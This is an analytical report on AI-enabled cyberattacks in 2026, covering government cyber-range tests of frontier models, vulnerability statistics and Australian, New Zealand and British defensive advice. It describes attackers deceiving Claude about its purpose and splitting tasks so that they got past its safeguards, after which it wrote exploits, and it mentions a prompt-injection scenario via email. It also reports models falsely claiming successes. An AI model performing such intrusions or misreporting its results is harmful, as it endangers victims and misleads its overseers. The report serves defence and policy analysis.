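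Computing power matters as well as the choice of model. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that the two ranges come from, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power that a model used improved its performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers found no point at which the gains stopped.

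AISI acknowledged that its ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. They had no active defenders, they lacked common security tools, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### How fast the models are improving

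AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold in a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. METR, a research non-profit, has measured a similar doubling time in software engineering, of 4.2 months.

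The estimates have weak points. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good the best models are. AISI timed real people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. It also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

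However, attackers may not have the best models. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. It has since measured a shorter lag, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. The length of the lag matters for the Australian warning because criminals can run open-weight models without a company monitoring or refusing their requests.

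### How much better Mythos is at finding and exploiting flaws

There is much stronger evidence that AI has improved at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the public evidence on both in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of exploitation ability and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, and Epoch AI was 90% confident that the lead was between 3 and 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI found that people who saw little difference between the two models had often compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or used tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

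AI companies supplied many of the index's scores, and most of its benchmarks measure exploitation in artificial conditions. ExploitGym, for example, gives the model a description of a real flaw and switches off the standard protections that would make the flaw harder to exploit. Still, the jump appears across several tests designed by different organisations, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of a single test.

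The models had already mastered every good benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, including companies that had used Mythos to check their own software. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

The companies had also started searching much harder, so this does not by itself prove a leap in AI ability. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Aisle, a start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

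The most useful test case was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Curl is only one project and has been checked unusually well, so we can't infer from this result how many flaws Mythos would find in the neglected software that many Australian organisations run.

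Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, although Mythos was better at judging how serious a flaw was and raised fewer false alarms. This is partly because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to prove that a suspected flaw is real, so people don't have to check it.

Britain's government has seen similar results on its own systems. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes Project DROMOS, a four-week trial that officials extended to live government networks. The AI found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. Attackers could also have looked for these weaknesses, but the article does not report that any did.

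### How much the models still need people

Early users of Mythos described it as less impressive than its reputation suggested. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the future of AI in security might depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their work. But an unnamed source told Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that Mythos found more than its predecessors even with a weaker prompt, which lowers the barrier for less skilled users.

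The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models against a defended network, giving each one an attacking computer but no supporting software. It scored the models only on actions that the network's logs confirmed, a sensible precaution because models sometimes report successes they have not had. Only Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. As the headline indicates, the ranking no longer held once inexpensive software was added. This agrees with ASD's note on harnesses, and it means that a ranking of models without supporting software is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with one of them.

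### GPT-6 Astra and a hardened network

On 1 December 2026, five weeks after the Australian report, AISI published a result that removed some doubts about its earlier tests. Its new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

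Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol in its work on PHP. A model can therefore help skilled people find a critical flaw even if it cannot break into a hardened network by itself.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which had separate sections for the company's offices, system administrators and researchers, and automatic protection on its computers. The models began with a connection to the network but no password. AISI told them only to obtain the stored credentials of the research section's chief administrator account. The models tested ideas about how the services worked, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

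The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost only $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The much shorter time in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, was evidently not typical. The same article reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a 75% chance of success per run would do that only about 3% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

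| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, undefended) | Mythos, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial, undefended) | Mythos, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no human defenders) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
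| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Even in this test, the simulated organisation was not fully defended. Zorz listed AISI's caveats. The most important is that no security team, human or AI, was watching the network and responding to alarms. A competent team might have noticed the intruder and cut it off in 15 hours. The testers had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks today.

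Other limitations may mean the results understate the threat. AISI gave the models no human help, and thought that a person steering them, a larger budget or better supporting software could all improve the results. The test network also had no old, forgotten equipment, which may have made it harder to attack than many real ones, because ASD considered legacy technology Australia's biggest weakness.

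AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not buy the same attack for $168. In April, ASD thought most individuals might be unable to afford to run a frontier system. On these figures, cost is no longer much of an obstacle, and defenders depend more on the companies' safeguards and on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the range's design, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). "Step change" is a fair description of the test results. The results came too late to support what Marles wrote about the previous year, but they make the Australian report's forecasts more credible.

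### Attacks in which people used AI

In November 2025, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of a real attack, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company noticed the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

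People chose the targets and built a system that passed the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in small pieces that looked harmless on their own. They also falsely told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

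That estimate describes how the labour was divided, not how much of the attack's success was due to AI. A person can choose a target or decide whether to use a stolen password in minutes, but the whole operation may depend on those decisions. The group mostly used widely available hacking tools rather than new ones. Claude also made things up, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

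Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which would have let others look for the same intruders and confirm the story. Some suspected the company of advertising its product's power. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands in total, often several per second. The criticism is good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but less reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions to its model and had little to gain from admitting that spies had got past its safeguards.

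The campaign took place within the year that the Australian report covers, so it is good evidence for the warning's claim that state-sponsored hackers were using AI to do more with fewer people. Because Anthropic did not name the victims, the campaign is not evidence of an AI-enabled attack on Australia.

Anthropic had described a similar criminal case in its threat intelligence report of August 2025. One person used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them. The criminal used the model to help break in, choose which files to take and write the ransom notes, work that might otherwise have needed a team. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

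In November 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had sent Ukrainian targets a malicious program that used an open-weight model to write its commands, instead of carrying them in its own code. The commands, which gathered and copied files, were ordinary. The technique could make such programs harder for security software to recognise, but it did not let the hackers do anything new to a victim.

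These cases all happened before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they show that attackers did not need it. For the same reason, the attacks recorded in 2025 are a poor measure of what newer models make possible. foxphilip noted in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but covered real incidents in its 2026 edition, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

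None of this evidence shows how many attacks use AI. AI companies publish the cases they find interesting and can explain, and they can see only their own customers. Their reports are good evidence that a kind of attack exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. A rise in published cases could mean that more attackers were using AI, or that the companies had become better at catching them.

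### Measurements of time to exploit

ASD's claim that defenders once "had months to patch" can be compared with a series of measurements by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. Mandiant calculates the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack, for vulnerabilities that became public in a given period and that attackers are known to have used.

| Vulnerabilities from | Average time to exploit |
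|---|---|
| 2018-19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021-22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |

ASD was therefore right that defenders had about two months, on average, as recently as 2019. But the average had halved by 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year, so AI models capable of writing exploits cannot have caused that part of the fall. More professional criminal groups, automatic scanning of the internet and the quick publication of demonstration code are more likely explanations.

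The drop to 5 days in 2023 came before AI models were good at this kind of work, and it also depends heavily on how Mandiant calculated the average. The company excluded 15 extreme values, and including them would have raised the average to 47 days. Excluding them is defensible, because a few very old or very early attacks can distort an average, but a figure this sensitive to the method is weak evidence on its own.

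A second difficulty is that Mandiant's average includes attacks that began before a patch existed. Of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities it studied for 2023, attackers had used 97 before the software's maker released a patch. As the share of such attacks grows, the average falls, even if attackers take as long as before to exploit flaws that have a patch. Yet only the time between a patch's release and an attack affects how quickly an organisation should install updates.

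Of the other 41 vulnerabilities, 12% had a known attack within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Defenders had more than a month to patch nearly half of them, although the headline average for that year was five days. Mandiant also included only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, leaving out the far larger number with no known attack.

ASD's figures for 2025-26, generally two weeks and in some cases two days, suggest that exploitation remained fast. They don't extend this series, because ASD tracked different vulnerabilities and measured the interval differently.

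In an assessment that the British government declassified in 2025, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation was already short, and AI would shorten it further, according to Tech Monitor. The assessment was a forecast by people with access to intelligence, not a measurement.

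To identify AI's contribution, researchers would have to look for a change that the older causes do not explain. They could track patched flaws for which nobody had published demonstration code. Attackers must work out how to exploit these flaws themselves, and AI should make that work faster. If the time to exploit these flaws fell sharply in 2026, but the time for flaws with published code did not, AI would be the most likely reason.

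### New Zealand's assessment

The New Zealand government published its annual assessment on 24 September 2026, a month before Australia's. Its main judgement is that AI is rapidly reshaping the threat. Catriona Robinson, who heads the agency responsible, said attackers were already using AI to increase the "speed, scale and sophistication" of their attacks. This repeats the Five Eyes wording. Because the agencies share intelligence and agree on language, their warnings do not independently confirm one another.

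NCSC NZ's *Cyber Threat Report 2026* (2026) gives a more specific timeline than the Australian report. The agency believes that by early 2027 malicious actors may have abilities that only the leading frontier models had in September. That implies a lag of about half a year, which is roughly consistent with AISI's measurements of open-weight models. The forecast is tentative, but readers will be able to check it because it includes a date.

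New Zealand's cyber security agency recorded four serious (C2) incidents in 2025-26, as many as in the previous ten years combined. It handled 369 incidents of potential national significance and linked 162 of them to criminals or others seeking money, 18% more than the year before. It described these criminals as more persistent and aggressive and listed AI among their tools for phishing and scams, but it did not attribute the four C2 incidents to AI. Four is a small number, and a single active gang could account for several of them.

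### Britain's assessment

The British NCSC came closest to answering the question that the Australian report left open, in an annual review published on 3 November, a week after ASD's. Martin reported that officials cited the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities as a sign that AI was transforming security, but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

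This is a serious problem for Marles's claim that attackers were exploiting flaws at an unprecedented scale, at least if he meant that this had already happened. Britain and Australia use much the same software and share intelligence, so a large increase in one country should be visible in the other. The claim could still be true, because exploitation can go unnoticed for months. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also says that AI had already been observed making intrusions more efficient. Attackers can save effort without carrying out more attacks.

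Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, nevertheless warned of "the real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Like Marles, he used the word "unprecedented", but he was referring to the coming months. He said the reason was that people could now discover and exploit weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, not that AI had invented new ways to attack.

The NCSC's central judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. The Australian and New Zealand versions say "sophistication" instead of "efficiency", but "efficiency" better describes most of the documented attacks, in which AI did familiar work with less human labour. The judgement about goals applies to spies and criminals, not to AI agents like the one that reached the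 Medicare site.

| | Australia | New Zealand | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI increases | Scale, speed and sophistication (Marles) | Speed, scale and sophistication | Speed, scale and efficiency |
| What it has not changed | The kinds of threat (ASD) | The value of basic defences | Attackers' goals |
| Main forecast | Less time to patch over the coming year | Attackers may have frontier abilities by early 2027 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 |

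The NCSC called the last of these forecasts "highly likely", which means 80% to 90% on the British government's scale of probability. It dropped that qualification in the headline of its own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), which described the country as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The review also forecast that China and Russia would routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028, which suggests that the NCSC did not think they were doing so yet.

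Most of the successful attacks in the British review used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords or deception (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. This figure supports ASD's statement that the methods were not new, but it doesn't measure the use of AI, which could have helped with any of the four.

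The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases, down from 429 in its previous review. The number it rated as nationally significant fell by about 60%, from 204 to 80, in the year when Mythos appeared. As with Australia's national security incidents, attackers may have become harder to detect, or the agency may have graded incidents differently. But these figures do not show a surge in damaging attacks on Britain caused by AI.

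## The agency's advice, and what followed to December 2026

Most of the Australian Signals Directorate's advice would be sensible even if AI had not yet caused any extra attacks. The agency published three short key actions with the October report. On 6 July, it had issued much longer instructions to government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and large companies in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026). These instructions assume an attacker who can develop an exploit within hours, use it on many victims at once and move quickly from the first break-in to theft or extortion.

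### Patching and old equipment

In July the Australian Signals Directorate told large organisations to rapidly patch vulnerabilities "of all severities" in their internet-facing services, or protect the services another way. Websites and remote-access systems come first because anyone on the internet can reach them.

Organisations have had good reason to sort flaws by severity, because their staff have limited time and a flaw rated 9 out of 10 usually needs attention more than one rated 4. But each rating describes a single flaw, and ASD had warned in April that attackers can chain lesser flaws together. One minor flaw might reveal the names of a server's users, another might allow unlimited guesses at their passwords, and a third might let an ordinary user read an administrator's files. An attacker who combines all three could take over the server.

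Patching everything is a lot of work, so ASD wants organisations to automate it where they safely can. It recommends choosing software makers that release security patches separately from new features, because a small correction is less likely to break something than a redesign and is therefore safer to install automatically. ASD also suggests cloud services whose providers do the patching, though customers then depend on the provider to patch quickly.

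ASD asked boards to accept less risk from unsupported products and replace them much more urgently. Until those products are replaced, it said, organisations should watch them closely and add other protections. ASD also told organisations to list their internet-facing services every day and remove any they don't need. Automated scans will find forgotten test websites as easily as a company's main site.

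New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice on a single page, *Frontier AI*. It set the same short-term schedule for replacing inadequate systems as for fixing flaws and securing settings. That is ambitious, because replacing the software that runs a hospital or a factory can take years.

### Passwords, passkeys and intruders

In October the Australian Signals Directorate advised everyone to review their privacy settings and turn on multi-factor authentication or passkeys. Stolen passwords are still one of attackers' main tools. With multi-factor authentication, a password alone is not enough to log in, because the user must also give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

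A passkey replaces the password with a secret key stored on the user's device, and it works only with the genuine site. Someone who lands on a perfect copy of their bank's website may type in a password and a code, which the criminal can use immediately, but a passkey won't work there. Passkeys don't help if a scammer persuades the victim to transfer money.

The Australian Signals Directorate also advised large organisations to limit what an intruder can do by giving the accounts used by each internet-facing service as little access as possible, and by separating those services from one another and from the corporate network. An attacker who breaks into an organisation's website then has to break into another system to reach its payroll.

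ASD wants software to examine security logs and respond automatically, but only with actions that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". For example, a program could suspend one suspicious account overnight, and staff could restore it if the alarm was false. It also advises organisations to keep protected backups and test whether they can quickly block network traffic and reset every user's password.

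### Reporting incidents

When attackers move within days, a late report helps fewer people. If the first victim of a new exploit calls ASD the same day, the agency can warn others who use the same product. If the victim's lawyers review the matter for a month first, attackers may already have hit many of those others.

The burden of reporting falls on the victim, while other organisations get much of the benefit, so ASD has to make reporting seem safe as well as useful. According to Martin, the October report stressed that the agency "is not a regulator" and shares what victims provide only with their express consent.

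The government's own bodies have set a poor example for small businesses, which might reasonably ask why they should report incidents more diligently than a department does. Few federal entities report most of their incidents, according to iTnews, which said persistent underreporting could prevent ASD from spotting new patterns of attack and giving timely advice.

### AI for defence, and the objection to it

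ASD wrote in October that organisations "must embrace AI" to become more resilient. One objection is that an organisation with unsupported servers and weak passwords has more urgent needs to spend money on.

In guidance dated 27 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had already written that AI "is not a replacement for strong cyber security fundamentals". It warned that poorly designed or poorly governed AI systems could open new routes for attackers, for example by having too much access. An attacker might use instructions hidden in an email to control an AI assistant that reads incoming messages and can also change passwords.

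The advice to federal agencies that month also put the basics first and made AI a medium-term goal. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that ASD attached a six-step model in which agencies adopt AI for defence only after they have secured their settings, reduced the number of ways attackers can get in and dealt with legacy systems.

The July guidance follows the same order. ASD told organisations to patch, but only to "consider" using AI, under human supervision, to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, analyse logs and test their defences. "Must embrace" is therefore stronger than that advice. Defenders who have done the basics still have good reason to use AI, because a person who reads logs once a day will be too late to stop an intruder who needs only hours.

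AI agents need tighter limits because they can act as well as advise. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reported that the agency wanted security, governance and assurance to develop alongside the agents' abilities. An agent that can change firewall rules can cut off every customer, which is far more harmful than wasting an analyst's time by sorting alarms badly.

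### From the Essential Eight to the ASD Essentials

On 15 October, twelve days before the threat report, ASD launched a framework called the ASD Essentials. It builds on the Essential Eight, a list of measures the agency first released in 2017. *Cyber security an evergrowing issue*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, lists all eight. The last column below is an assessment of how much each measure helps when an attacker exploits a flaw before anyone has patched it.

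| Measure | What it involves | Value if the exploit comes before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Updating programs such as browsers | None against that flaw |
| Patch operating systems | Updating Windows, Linux and similar systems | None against that flaw |
| Multi-factor authentication | Asking for a second proof of identity | Hinders an intruder who then tries stolen passwords |
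| Restrict administrative privileges | Letting few people change whole systems | Limits what the intruder can control |
| Application control | Allowing only approved programs to run | Can block the intruder's tools |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Blocking small programs inside documents | Helps if the attack arrives in a document |
| User application hardening | Turning off risky features | Helps if the flaw is in a feature that is off |
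| Regular backups | Keeping copies of data and settings | Allows recovery, but does not undo theft |

Only two of the eight measures depend on patching before an attack. This supports ASD's view that the familiar defences still work against faster attacks, provided organisations use the other six.

Many federal bodies must reach maturity level two of the Essential Eight, on a scale from zero to three. In February 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still recommended at least that level for government entities, along with better logging. By June it intended to retire the framework within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*.

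The replacement is for federal bodies, critical infrastructure and large organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate's announcement, *ASD Essentials*, describes three initial chapters. The first covers ordinary office and business systems and is the direct successor to the Essential Eight. The second covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power switches. The third is for organisations that rely entirely on certain kinds of cloud service.

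Each chapter has principles, actions and domains, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). Principles are the results an organisation should achieve, actions are the steps towards them, and domains are groups of business functions and equipment with similar risks. An organisation gets a separate maturity rating for each domain, so a bank could protect its payment systems to a high standard before it works on its meeting-room screens.

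The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials* framework does not yet have a chapter on AI. Its home page offers a supplementary publication on AI considerations, and iTnews reported in June that AI agents might become a separate subject later.

Stephanie Crowe, the head of the ACSC, called the Essentials "practical, prioritised guidance". Prins Ralston, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, was less sure. He told Information Age that the question had changed from whether an organisation had ticked the box to whether its security works. He thought the new question was better, "but someone has to answer it".

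The Australian government's registered programme has just over 400 assessors, who concentrate on government and big business. Ralston argued that businesses will struggle to apply the Essentials without access to people with suitable skills and certifications. His society, which publishes Information Age, represents technology professionals and so has an interest in demand for them. But the difficulty is real, because deciding whether a defence works takes more judgement than checking whether it is switched on.

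Information Age wrote that the Essentials replace the Essential Eight, but ASD will maintain both during a transition. Organisations must meet their existing legal obligations until regulators announce changes.

### Security before availability

Organisations test patches because a patch can break a system. If they follow ASD's advice on patching and spend less time on testing, they will install more faulty patches.

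Installing more patches also raises the chance of a fault. If, for example, one patch in 500 breaks something important, a company that installs 50 patches a month has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure each month. At 200 patches a month, the chance is about 33%.

In the AAP article that The Queenslander published on the day of the report, Bradshaw, ASD's director-general, said "system security must be prioritised over system availability" because new AI models were discovering more vulnerabilities. She also said "the prospect of compromise has increased".

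The warning that outages would probably become "the new normal" is the reporter's paraphrase of her words. It covered outages from software updates as well as attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate had already asked boards in July to accept more risk of internet-facing services being "briefly unavailable" because of hurried repairs, more frequent maintenance or a bad patch. Boards have to decide this in advance, because a technician who expects to be blamed for an outage will delay the work.

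A made-up example shows when delaying a patch to test it stops being worthwhile. A company tests each patch for five days. One patch in 100 would otherwise cause an outage costing $50,000, so testing saves $500 per patch on average. During those five days there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone will use the flaw to break in, at a cost of $500,000, so waiting costs $250 on average, less than testing saves. If faster exploits raise that chance to 1 in 500, waiting costs $1,000 on average and the company should patch at once.

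The answer also changes if the company can undo a bad patch quickly. If that cuts the cost of an outage to $5,000, testing saves only $50 per patch, so patching immediately is better even at the original risk of attack. This is why ASD recommends automatic patching only if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or the organisation can easily roll it back.

An hour's outage is far more serious for a hospital or a water company, where it may put lives at risk, than for an online shop. ASD limited its request to brief outages of internet-facing services. It told organisations to use a risk assessment to decide which other devices to patch quickly.

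### CI Fortify

Operators of critical infrastructure can also protect a system by disconnecting it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has advised them on this since October 2025 in a programme called CI Fortify. In *CI Fortify* (2025), ASD asks operators to identify the systems they need to deliver each critical service, and then to find the points where they can cut those systems' connections to everything else.

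The operator should be able to isolate these systems from the internet and other networks for three months without interrupting the critical service. It should also be able to rebuild them quickly, because isolation is of little use if the attacker has already installed something harmful on them.

Three months is a demanding target. Staff may have to operate on site equipment that they normally control from another city, and replace data that suppliers usually send automatically. Isolated systems also can't receive patches in the usual way.

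In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its foreign partners released detailed technical advice. ASD's *CI Fortify* (2026) covers ways of dividing a network into separate parts, lists of permitted addresses, and "routing black holes", which make a router discard traffic to or from chosen places. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, the advice is meant for when "crisis or conflict strikes", so an operator would not disconnect for three months every time a new flaw was published.

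AI is only one of the reasons for the programme. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* says that state-sponsored actors and criminals routinely target Australian infrastructure to spy on it and to prepare for later sabotage. It also says that geopolitical instability and new technologies, including advanced AI, are increasing attackers' "capability and intent". AI could plausibly make attackers more capable, but their intent depends more on politics.

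### The outages of 11 to 17 November

Two weeks after Bradshaw's warning, a series of large outages began in the United States. Between 11 and 17 November, they affected Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), ASD's American counterpart. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

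The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

The NSA's outage comes closest to what Bradshaw had described. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the agency's efforts to patch flaws found with AI. If so, AI contributed to the outage by prompting hurried repairs rather than through an attack.

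That explanation applies to one outage, and the others happening in the same week is not enough reason to extend it to them. Large computer systems failed before AI could find software flaws, and several failures close together draw attention to ones that might otherwise have made only local news. Showing that faster patching was making outages more common would require comparing their number and causes over a much longer period.

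Recent major outages around the world had also affected Australia's Defence organisation, according to Blenkin (2026) in *Becoming cyber-resilient*, an article in Australian Defence Magazine on 18 November. Blenkin described the outages as a useful opportunity to test how well Defence's systems hold up in circumstances short of a major conflict.

### What the Australian government did next

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) did not soften its advice after the outages. On 17 November it issued *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent*, an alert with its highest rating, "critical". Critical alerts normally concern a particular vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, but in this one ASD asked every organisation that runs a network to patch faster in general.

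The agency wrote that it was still responding to incidents in which attackers had used unpatched flaws. It told organisations to expect more frequent updates and to turn on automatic ones "where appropriate". It advised those that could not patch immediately to assess the risk, restrict access to the system and put temporary protections in place. A hospital or bank could take these steps while it tests a patch.

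ASD also wrote that "automated and AI-enabled tools" had helped attackers find and exploit flaws faster and across more systems. Attackers have scanned the internet automatically for many years, so by grouping the two kinds of tool, ASD again left open how much of the change was due to AI.

The alert repeated the October report's figure of a 30% rise in publicly reported vulnerabilities in 2025-26. The rise the year before was 28%, so growth had barely sped up, and AI had not yet visibly changed the annual trend by June.

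Meanwhile, the government was considering what to demand of AI companies. On the day of the report, AAP wrote in The Queenslander that ASD wanted a closer relationship with the companies that run frontier models to prepare for an expected wave of AI-enabled attacks. In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government was planning tougher action on AI. Albanese considered the direct effects of the breach minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

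A legal duty to report such breaches could keep the government from waiting another twelve weeks to learn of one. OpenAI had told the parliamentary inquiry it would support such a duty. The duty would do little about criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers. Australian organisations would still depend on the patches, passkeys and backups that ASD had already been recommending to defend against them.
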